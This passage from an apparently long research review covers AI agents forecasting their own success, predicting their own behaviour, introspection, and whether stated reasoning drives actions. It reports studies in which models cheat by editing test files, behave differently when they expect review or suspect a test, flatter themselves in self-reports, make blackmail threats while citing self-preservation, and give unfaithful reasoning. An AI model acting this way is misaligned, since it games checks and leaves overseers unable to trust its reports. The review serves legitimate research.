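| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Claude's forecast of success fell on 97% of the tasks, and it fell slightly more on successful attempts (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points). A user who stopped every Claude attempt whose forecast dropped below some level late in the work would have stopped good attempts about as often as bad ones.

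GPT's calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.19 over the same period, while its AUROC stayed at 0.53. Its average forecast came closer to the true success rate, but the forecasts were no better at identifying which attempts would fail.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend in some models. They had ten OpenAI and Claude models forecast their own success after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another software repair benchmark. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence first rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which improved their ranking of tasks by likelihood of success. It then rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail, which left the ranking worse than at the start.

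Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident during the work. Models that wrote a thinking trace did no better than those that didn't.

In these tests the working agent made its own forecasts, while Kaddour and colleagues used a second agent to read the record. That may explain why confidence rose in one experiment and fell in the other, although the models and tasks also differed.

### Looking for bugs, or just lowering the numbers

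The bug-finding prompt told the second agent to find problems, such as unhandled special cases. This is similar to looking for evidence against a single action, but the agent examined finished work. In one task, a library website failed to return a book identifier, and the repair added the identifier to the list of data the site fetches. A standard reviewer gave the repair, which failed, an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer gave the repair a 25% chance because it noticed that another function would still leave the identifier out of the output.

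The prompt reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

However, when forecasts are too high, lowering all of them improves calibration without adding any information. So Kaddour and colleagues checked whether the prompt lowered forecasts more for failed repairs than for successful ones.

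| Model | Average drop for successful repairs | Average drop for failed repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

The prompt made the GPT reviewer more pessimistic about everything. It seems to have helped the Gemini and Claude reviewers find real problems, though neither difference is statistically significant.

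A cheaper way to correct forecasts that are too high is recalibration, which uses past results to convert each stated forecast into the success rate that usually follows it. One common method, Platt scaling, fits the curve

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bf)}},$$

where *f* is the stated forecast, *p* is the corrected one, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to match past outcomes. Applied to GPT's standard forecasts after the attempt, it reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, far below the 0.30 that the bug-finding prompt achieved.

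If *b* is positive, the curve keeps the forecasts in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. With a ranking that weak, most corrected forecasts must be close to the overall success rate of 35%, so they are of little use for predicting which tasks will fail.

### Accepting and declining work

A forecast can also affect which tasks an agent takes on. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts to write short Python programs. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and received the result before the next offer.

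Each contract had a 50% chance of being one the model could solve. If a model accepts a share *s* of the solvable contracts and a share *u* of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per offer is

$$0.5s - 0.5u.$$

A model that accepts every contract earns nothing on average, while one that accepts all the solvable contracts and no others earns 50 cents per offer. A model that accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the others earns 20 cents per offer.

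GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before, and its profit stayed close to zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half, and its profit rose. Its AUROC did not improve and it was still overconfident, but by being more selective it made better use of its existing ability to rank contracts by their chance of success.

All the models made approximately rational decisions given their own forecasts. They accepted contracts above a certain stated probability of success and declined those below it, and they were somewhat risk-averse. But the probabilities were too high, which made the decisions worse. Even after repeated failures, every model's average forecast stayed above 50%.

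The test was easier than ordinary work in two ways. The instructions told the models to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence. The contracts also came only from tasks that the models in the original set had either all solved or all failed, so a general sense of difficulty was enough to tell the two groups apart.

### What a user loses by trusting raw forecasts

Suppose a user has 100 programming tasks to give to either an agent or a colleague. Compared with using the colleague, the user saves $30 on each task the agent gets right and loses $20 on each one it gets wrong. If the chance of success is *p*, delegating to the agent pays when

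$$30p > 20(1-p),$$

which means when *p* is above 40%.

The agent forecasts an 80% chance of success for 50 tasks and 60% for another 50. It would succeed on 23 of the first group and 12 of the second, so its average forecast is 70% but its success rate is 35%. Its AUROC is 0.62, the same as GPT-5.2-Codex's before the attempts.

| How the user decides | Tasks given to the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
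| Trusts the raw forecasts | 100 | −$250 |
| Recalibrates them to 46% and 24% | 50 | +$150 |
| Knows every outcome in advance | 35 | +$1,050 |

Recalibration turns a loss into a gain, but the user still earns $900 less than with perfect foresight. Forecasts that ranked the tasks better could close some of that gap, but recalibration can't improve the ranking. Recalibration would help even less with the forecasts Gemini made before the attempts. These averaged 99%, so almost every task would get a corrected forecast close to the overall success rate of 22%.

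If a failure costs $60 instead of $20, the break-even chance of success rises to 67%. A user who trusts the raw forecasts gives the agent the 50 tasks rated at 80% and loses $930. After recalibration, no task is rated above 67%, so the colleague does them all and the user avoids that loss.

Recalibration also requires enough past results. If the 46% comes from 50 earlier tasks, its standard error is about 7 points, so the true rate could easily be below the break-even point of 40%. The user would need nearly 300 tasks with that forecast to be reasonably sure that the true rate is above 40%. Someone also has to check whether each task really succeeded, and the results may no longer apply if the user changes the model, its tools or the kind of work.

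A user can't tell from a low forecast, even a well-calibrated one, whether the task is hard or the instructions are unclear. The user may need to give a hard task to a more capable person, but may only need to answer a question if the instructions are unclear. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents rate these two kinds of doubt separately and ask for clarification when the instructions seemed incomplete. In household tasks where half of the instructions lacked a detail, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 48% of the incomplete ones when it rated the two separately, compared with 26% when it gave a single confidence score, and its questions were more often justified.

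### What a good ranking may be based on

Matsnev also tested whether confidence scores could predict failure on ordinary tasks. On WebShop, the last score GPT-5.1 gave in each attempt had an AUROC of 0.86 but a calibration error of 0.48, so the scores were useful for ranking attempts but could not be read as probabilities. On REAL, a benchmark of simulated websites, the same method ranked attempts slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.42.

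Some high AUROC scores reflect only the length of the attempt. On ALFWorld, Matsnev multiplied together the confidence scores from every step and got an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.96, depending on the prompt. Replacing the confidence scores with random numbers gave an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.94. Failed attempts are usually longer, and the product tends to fall as steps are added. Length can't help someone decide whether to start a task, because it isn't known yet.

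Asking for forecasts may also distract the agent from its work. Across five models and five benchmarks, the success rate fell from 28.6% with a simple confidence score to 27.0% with the most detailed reporting. With about 2,500 attempts per method, a difference this small could be due to chance.

Recalibration can't improve a ranking, so *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tests training instead. At every step, a Qwen2.5-7B agent stated the chance that its attempt would succeed, and it earned a higher reward when this forecast was close to the final outcome.

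On ALFWorld, four versions of this training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this reduction came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of all steps came from successful attempts, so an agent that always forecast a 6% chance of success would have had almost no calibration error.

The ranking improved too, but by less. For forecasts made in the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the most confident tenth of these forecasts, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent's overall success rate stayed at about 20%.

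Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. Training made no clear difference here, with an AUROC of 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. The agent had learned to recognise earlier which tasks it was likely to fail. That could help a user decide which tasks to delegate, but not whether to abandon one attempt and start another. In TextWorld, training helped the agent distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task in the first few steps, but the advantage disappeared over the whole attempt.

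If forecasts mainly reflect the difficulty of a task, a user may not need to ask the agent for one. *Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and Girit, 2026) describes a method that predicts success on a new coding task from features of the task, such as its description and the state of the code, and from the past results of the agent's model and the software around it.

### Agents that predict their own scores

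Wiedmann and colleagues asked agents to predict their scores on four tasks in astronomy and genomics. Each task came with a specialist model that the agent could use. The specialist did better than the agent's own language model on three tasks and worse on the fourth, a set of astronomy questions.

They measured the error as

$$\frac{\text{predicted score} - \text{actual score}}{|\text{specialist's score} - \text{language model's score}|},$$

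so a positive number means that the agent overestimated its result.

| Agent | Average error, three tasks | Average error, astronomy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.093 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3.5-122B with a scoring tool | 0.002 | −0.002 |
| Step-3.7-Flash | 0.073 | 0.285 |
| Step-3.7-Flash with a scoring tool | 0.026 | 0.065 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.092 | 0.131 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.016 | −0.043 |

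Claude Sonnet 5, the newest model in any of these forecasting experiments, slightly underestimated its chances of success on average. This is encouraging, but over- and underestimates cancel out in an average, so its individual predictions may have been much less accurate. The measure also leaves out attempts that ran out of time, which were 19% of all attempts in the main experiment with the Qwen models.

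The scoring tool compared the agent's work with the correct answers, which a user would not normally have. A realistic substitute would be a set of similar problems with known answers. Telling agents to check their work made little difference, because in about three quarters of attempts without the tool, they checked only the format of the answer. Giving agents a full recipe for the task made their predictions much more accurate.

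The astronomy questions also tested whether agents would answer directly when they could do better than the specialist. The language model could answer 97% of the questions alone, while the specialist scored 67%. Yet the Qwen agents used the specialist in 99.8% of attempts and averaged 69%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 68%, and its predictions were off by less than two points on average. An agent can therefore forecast a mediocre score accurately but fail to identify that it could score higher by answering the questions itself.

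## Predicting one's own behaviour

To forecast how a long task will end, an agent has to predict what it will itself choose to do along the way. As before, $c_t$ is the agent's record at step *t* and $\pi$ is its policy. If the agent takes action $a_1$, the probability of one particular course of events is

$$P(o_2, a_2, \ldots, a_n, o_{n+1} \mid c_1, a_1) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(o_{t+1} \mid c_t, a_t)\,\prod_{t=2}^{n} \pi(a_t \mid c_t).$$

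The first product describes the environment, and a world model can supply it. The second describes the agent's own later choices, so the agent has to predict what it will do at each step. The chance of success is the sum of the probabilities of all the courses of events that end well.

Suppose the agent with the nearly full disk has a 50% chance of finding an unexplained folder, and that deleting the folder without asking would ruin the task. Otherwise the task succeeds 90% of the time. If the agent always asks, its chance of success is 90%. If it deletes the folder without asking 40% of the time, its chance is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 72%. An agent that knows everything about the disk but wrongly expects that it will always ask will still forecast 90%.

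### Three sources of a correct self-prediction

A model that says it would ask about the folder can be right for different reasons.

| Source | Why the prediction is right | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge of how models behave | Most AI assistants would ask | This model differs from most |
| A learned self-description | Training left the model describing itself as cautious, and it is | Later training changes the behaviour but not the description |
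| Access to the process itself | The model works out its choice internally and reports it | The choice depends on many steps or on observations still to come |

For reliability, only the prediction's accuracy matters, so any of the three will do. But general knowledge is least useful when one model is more reckless than the others, which is when a user most needs a warning. It also gives no reason to ask the model about itself, since another model could answer equally well.

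Introspection requires access to the process being reported on. Researchers test for it by looking for privileged access, which is knowledge a model has of itself that an outside observer with the same evidence could not have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case in which a model seemed to have privileged access but did not. The model could report its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. But when told to write a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting, and a different model that read the same text could guess the temperature just as well.

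### Testing a model against an outsider

The standard test uses two separate conversations. In one, researchers describe a case and ask the model what it would do. In the other, they put the model in that case and record what it does. They then compare the accuracy of the model's predictions with two baselines. The first is always guessing the model's most common answer, which can be quite accurate. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always guessing "even" is right 80% of the time. The second is the predictions of another model trained on the first model's behaviour.

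Laine and colleagues (2024) included an early task of this type, Predict Tokens, in their Situational Awareness Dataset, which measures what models know about themselves and their circumstances. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) then added the comparison with a second model. They asked about a property of the answer so that the model could not simply give the answer. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should predict that the second character of its answer would be "u". The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning first.

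Without training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 3.1 70B, trained on examples of its own behaviour, predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, predicted Llama with only 31.8% accuracy. Llama also predicted GPT-4o less accurately (36.6%) than GPT-4o predicted itself. More examples did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

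Another experiment makes it unlikely that the model relied on a fixed description of itself. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it behaved. Although they gave it no new examples of self-prediction, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour only 21.7%.

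The advantage disappeared on harder questions. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of their own reply. They could predict whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", but a different model could predict this too. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, the training consistently improved scores only on Predict Tokens, the task most like the training questions.

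Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model may compute the first word of its answer internally and then derive the property from it. This would explain the failures, because a model cannot compute a whole story in the single internal pass that produces one word. An agent's tenth action is even harder to predict this way, since it depends on nine observations that do not yet exist.

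### Whether the advantage is self-knowledge

Llama and GPT-4o may each predict themselves better simply because they differ from each other in many ways. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controlled for this by including nearly identical models, such as ones built in the same way from different random starting points.

Song and colleagues used a domain where a model's inner workings can be measured directly. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so comparing the probabilities of two sentences shows which one it favours. They also asked each of 21 open models which sentence was better English. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model.

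They found no such advantage. The more similar two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities, and a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on which of two words should come next, gave the same result, including for nonsense text with no right answer.

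The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Song and colleagues gave their models no training in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues' models were also poor at it before training. A decisive experiment would repeat the training with an outside model that differs from the first model only in its random starting point.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report in *Me, Myself, and π* that newer models show a self-advantage without any such training. Their tasks include predicting the *k*-th word of a reply and recognising which of five similar questions produced a given answer. On average, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But the other models had not trained on the target's behaviour, and the comparison did not control for similarity, so Song and colleagues' objection applies more strongly here.

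In one task close to what an agent needs, Naphade and colleagues had a model answer an ethical dilemma ten times with a thinking trace, then asked it, without a trace, to predict what it would choose after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. This may not require a model to foresee its own reasoning, though, because the request for a prediction may just make it consider the dilemma more carefully. In Qwen3-32B, the request spread the model's attention over more of the dilemma, which the researchers think leads to a broader analysis.

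### Reporting preferences learned in training

The best evidence that models can describe what drives their choices comes from Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character weighed five features, such as floor space and ceiling height, using random weights between −100 and 100. The training examples showed 50 choices per character but never the weights. Because the weights were random, the models could not use common sense to work out, for example, that Macbeth disliked high ceilings.

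In new conversations, the researchers asked the fine-tuned models how heavily they weighed each feature, and compared the answers with the weights that best explained the models' actual choices. The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models' answers were almost unrelated to those weights (0.10 and −0.01), so the fine-tuned models were not just guessing from general knowledge.

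Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75. It also improved reports about choices the researchers had not shaped. For 100 new characters, whose preferences the models had to imagine, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

Plunkett and colleagues avoid calling this introspection, because fine-tuning on choices may also have taught the models to state the matching weights without introspecting when they answer. Naphade and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale. After they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its replies with particular words, it got better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", a question that was not in the training data. Training a model to behave in a certain way can therefore also teach it to describe that behaviour. This should help make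 self-descriptions reliable, provided that later training updates the behaviour and the description together.

### Signals inside the model

A model's internal state, the numbers it computes as it processes a text, may contain information about the model that does not appear in its output. Researchers look for this information with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on those numbers. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used that model's own internal state, and others used a different model's internal state for the same question.

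Over all questions, the model's own state gave little or no advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so one model's chance of success was a good guide to another's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. In this subset, the model's own state predicted its success about 5% better on factual questions, but no better on maths questions. This is probably because any capable model can detect that a maths problem is hard, whereas models differ in which facts they remember. The models therefore had a modest amount of privileged information, but a probe extracted it, so the result does not show that the models could report it.

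Models that do report on their internal states may be using only the text. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which a model learned from examples to predict labels derived from its own internal state. They trained a probe on only the input words, before the model had processed them, and it predicted the labels at least as accurately as the model did with the same number of examples. When they derived the labels from an arbitrary direction in the internal state, unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

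A second test put a false statement in the prompt that conflicted with the model's memory, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to rate the strength of its remembered answer as one of three levels. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. A probe given only the pair of words, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% and 57% of the time, respectively.

The 2025 concept-injection experiments by Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, avoid this problem. Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept directly to the internal state of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected "thought". Some models did in a fair proportion of trials, and they rarely reported one when nothing had been injected. The prompt was the same with and without an injection, so the models must have used internal information.

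Singh and colleagues question what that information was. Injecting a concept also makes the model's state unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting only that something was odd. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injected thought on these trials too. Even when the models had the option to answer that the prompt was responsible, they did not reliably distinguish prompts from injections. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, which may do better.

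The injection experiments do not settle whether a model can predict its own behaviour. They concern the model's state while it is answering, whereas a self-prediction concerns a later choice, perhaps made after several unexpected observations. A model could detect an injected thought about folders and still wrongly predict whether it would delete a folder.

Aoki and colleagues tested whether models could control their internal states. Four open models repeated the same sentence for 50 turns, and after each turn they received a score computed from their internal state. Since the words never changed, only an internal change could raise the score. The effects were small and inconsistent across models and datasets.

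### Stated and actual behaviour

The experiments so far mostly concern single words, simple choices and internal signals. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether twelve models could predict behaviour that matters more to a user, including caving in to pushback, cheating on tests, lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules while acting as an agent. They measured how often each model did these things in different situations and had the model predict those rates. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured rates.

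| What the model was given | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situations | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. The last column has an unfair advantage because it averages several answers, which removes some of their random error. A fairer comparison is whether each model's answers fit its own behaviour better than they fit other models' behaviour. With the exact questions, the correlation was 0.27 for the model's own behaviour and 0.25 for other models' behaviour. The best predictor of a model's behaviour was the average measured behaviour of the other models, with a correlation of 0.53.

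Showing a model its own earlier results raised the correlation to 0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 with the same record. The larger and newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the margin of error does not rule out a small improvement.

In some of the tests, there was little model-specific behaviour to predict. For instance, the school subjects that are hard for one model are largely hard for the others. But in the tests of agents following company rules, nearly all of the reliable variation was specific to the model, and the self-predictions were still weak, at 0.11 and 0.22. These were also the tests in which the model had to predict a long interaction from only the opening of the task.

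Asking models about "you" consistently made their answers more flattering. When a high rate was bad, models given only a description estimated their own rate at 15 percentage points below the rate for AI agents in general. A developer who cannot measure a behaviour directly may therefore do better to ask a model what a capable AI agent would do, which gives an equally accurate ranking with less of this bias.

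Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned each of four models on records of its own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour they had trained on, but the training changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. A published forecast of a bank run poses the same difficulty, because it has to remain true after people have reacted to it.

An agent that writes down a prediction of its own behaviour and then acts is in a different position, because the prediction is still in its context. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave eleven models questionnaires about their intentions and then a related task. When both took place in a single conversation, stated intentions and behaviour had an average correlation of 0.40 across tasks on risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to others'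 opinions), about the level found in people. Correlations for individual models ranged from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a figure that also includes a fourth task, on implicit bias. On that task, models that declared a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them.

When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, a model's answers no longer predicted its sycophancy. Its earlier answers may therefore have influenced its behaviour more than they revealed a stable tendency. Answers to broad personality questions were even less useful, predicting almost nothing in Kocielnik and colleagues' tests. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that, for several traits, models tended to act less on the statements they agreed with more strongly.

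### Temptation and pressure

A self-prediction is most useful when an agent has a reason to act against it. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) first gave seven models written dilemmas about work, such as whether to mark a failing test as skipped so that all the results looked good. They then gave the models 20 small programming tasks. In each task, four tests agreed with the written specification and a fifth contradicted it, so no correct program could pass them all. They counted it as cheating if a model edited the test file or changed its program to satisfy the faulty test.

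| Model | Shortcuts chosen in 200 dilemmas | Cheated in 120 programming attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 103 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 83 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2 | 120 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus chose the other 63 shortcuts between them, nearly all when told to imagine having human impulses. They cheated in 78 and 83 attempts respectively, less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never chosen a shortcut. The agents usually cheated knowingly. In 97% of the attempts with cheating, the thinking trace or its summary mentioned the conflict between the test and the specification.

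The result is a strong reason not to trust what a model says in a questionnaire, but it is weaker evidence about self-prediction. The dilemmas asked the model to choose what to do in a different situation, not to predict its behaviour on these tasks. The task instructions also conflicted, because they told the agent to follow the specification but said the task counted as accepted when all tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification came first and that the agent should report any conflict, the agent did not cheat in any of 280 further attempts.

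Among the three models that cheated in the original experiment, cheating rose from 68% to 86% when the agent was told that it had repeatedly failed and been criticised, but a threat of shutdown made no difference (67%). In the planned analysis, which combined the two kinds of pressure, the effect was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models declared a strong or absolute commitment to a rule in every run, but under pressure they broke it in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. As a forecast, "I will comply" was right about 95% of the time, but because the models made this commitment in every run, it could not help predict which runs would break the rule.

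Some of the gap between what a model says and what it does is also inconsistency. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compared a model's moral judgement of a situation with its action in that situation, and measured a gap of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was still 0.10 when the pressure was removed from the same scenarios, because rewording a question can change a model's answer. A study without this control would have overestimated the effect of pressure by about a factor of two.

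### When the model notices the test

Checking a self-prediction requires putting the model in the situation, and a model that recognises the situation as a test may behave differently than it would in real work. To vary this directly, Ozer and Nti told some agents that a human auditor would review every change to the files. Cheating fell from 97% to 75% of attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 95% to 43% for Kimi K3, but DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini cheated about as often as before. For some models, the prediction "I would not cheat" would therefore be closer to the truth when they expect a review.

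Evidence from models that suspect a test without being prompted to is harder to interpret. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots, compared hazardous tasks in which the model's reasoning mentioned a possible test with those in which it did not. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the tasks where it mentioned a test and 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused this difference, because more obviously dangerous tasks may both look more like tests and prompt more caution. When the models controlled the robot step by step, they mentioned a possible test in only 6% of episodes with visible reasoning, and they did not always act safely when they did. In one episode, a model noted that the right behaviour in a test might be to refuse, and then poured the liquid anyway.

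Experiments that manipulate a model's suspicion that it is being tested have had mixed results. According to the review in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one team found that inserting this suspicion into the reasoning of open models had little effect on their behaviour, while another found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. If an agent is already in use, a developer can avoid part of the problem by comparing its self-predictions with logs of its ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

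## Whether the stated prediction drives the action

An agent can predict well and act well without using the predictions it writes. The Qwen Team found that predictions in thinking traces became more accurate as the agent's success rose, but did not test whether one caused the other. To test this, researchers have to change the text between the agent's context and its action.

### Three explanations for one transcript

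Suppose the agent with the nearly full disk writes that its command will delete twelve archives and free 60 gigabytes. It runs the command, which frees 60 gigabytes. At least three causal explanations could fit these events.

| Arrangement | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| The prediction shapes the action | The agent hesitates between deleting the archives and moving them. It works out that deletion would free more than the 50 gigabytes it needs, so it deletes them. |
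| A settled action shapes the prediction | The owner's request mentions deleting old backups, and the agent settles on that at once. It then describes what the command will do. |
| The context shapes both | A file listing shows twelve archives with a total size of 60 gigabytes. The listing makes deletion attractive and also supplies the numbers for the prediction. |

The prediction is accurate every time, so its accuracy doesn't show which arrangement is the real one. If the prediction had been only 10 gigabytes, an agent guided by it would have looked for another way to free the space, while an agent not guided by it would have run the command anyway.

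A correlation between good predictions and good results doesn't show that the predictions drive the actions either. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are clear and half are confusing. On clear tasks, its predictions are right 95% of the time and it succeeds 90% of the time. On confusing tasks, the figures are 55% and 30%. Even if the predictions have no influence on its actions, the agent will succeed on 68% of the tasks where its prediction is right and only 36% of those where it is wrong.

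### Tests of influence

The most direct test replaces the prediction with a false one and keeps everything else the same. If *c* is the context, *a* the action, *p* the agent's own prediction and *p′* the false one, the effect of the replacement is

$$\pi(a \mid c, p) - \pi(a \mid c, p').$$

Suppose the agent runs the delete command in 90% of attempts after its own prediction. If the rate falls to 20% when that prediction is replaced with one that the command will destroy the only copy of a database, the prediction strongly affects the action. If the rate falls only to 88%, the prediction has little effect in that situation.

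| Test | Result if the prediction drives the action | Result if it only accompanies the action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the prediction with a false one | The action changes to suit the false prediction | The action stays the same | The agent may reject or correct the false text |
| Delete the prediction | The action changes, often for the worse | The action stays the same | Deletion also removes text and computation that may help by themselves |
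| Have the agent write the action first | Actions get worse | Actions stay the same | The agent may think about the outcome before it writes anything |
| Read the preferred action before the prediction appears | The preference often changes afterwards | The preference already matches the final action | An early preference may still depend on later text to survive |

Replacing, deleting or moving the prediction cannot show whether the agent had already settled on an action before predicting or whether the same context produced both the prediction and the action, because the prediction has no influence on the action in either case. To tell these cases apart, researchers can change the agent's preferred action directly and see whether the prediction changes with it.

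Some agents already write the action first, such as Li and colleagues' molecule-design agent.

### Why inserted text can mislead

A sentence inserted into a model's trace by somebody else may affect the model differently from one it wrote itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with stories in which a model could threaten to expose somebody's private information. The researchers added sentences that might discourage the threat, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences written by hand or copied from other traces had little effect on how often the model made the threat.

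Sentences that the model had produced itself had much more effect than sentences pasted into the trace. To get the model's own sentences, Macar and colleagues cut the trace off at that point, had the model continue it many times, and kept the continuations with the meaning they wanted. Some kinds of sentence reduced the rate of threats by up to 100%. Pasted sentences often did not fit the surrounding reasoning, and the model ignored or quickly overrode them.

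If an agent keeps deleting after someone pastes in a false prediction, that is only weak evidence that its own predictions don't affect its actions. A better test would be to cut the trace off just before the prediction, have the agent write a hundred predictions from that point, and compare what it does after predictions that mention a loss with what it does after the others.

Deletion has a similar problem, because the model may write the same thing again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore regenerated the trace until the idea no longer appeared. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four attempts. Removing them hardly changed the decision to blackmail, though a reader of the trace would probably have taken self-preservation for the motive. Sentences that planned the blackmail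 were harder to remove and had more effect on the decision.

Models could also behave differently because they notice the tampering. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The models detected edits no more often than chance, or only slightly more often when warned that somebody might have edited their reasoning. When told there was an edit, they could often find an inserted irrelevant sentence (42.5% to 89.5% of the time, depending on the model), but almost never the place where a step was missing. Detection therefore probably doesn't explain most of the results below. The strongest commercial models may be better at detecting edits, but Napa and colleagues could not test them because their interfaces don't let outsiders supply the reasoning. The same restriction limits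 most experiments of this kind to open models.

### From answers to intermediate steps

Early research on unfaithful reasoning studied how models answer questions. In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed that a cue in the prompt could change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer changed when they cut its reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, or replaced it with filler. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues found that models trained to write long thinking traces also failed to mention hints that had influenced them.

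A model's written reasoning can drive its answer without showing a reader the real cause of that answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model a hint and collected reasoning that never mentioned it. They then moved this reasoning into prompts that didn't contain the hint. The more of it they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer.

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, applied the replacement test to an agent built on GPT-4o. The agent first answers a question step by step. A second model then rewrites the first step to contradict the original, and the agent continues from there to a new answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rates how similar the two answers are. If they are nearly the same despite a strong contradiction, Khanzadeh counts the reasoning as unfaithful.

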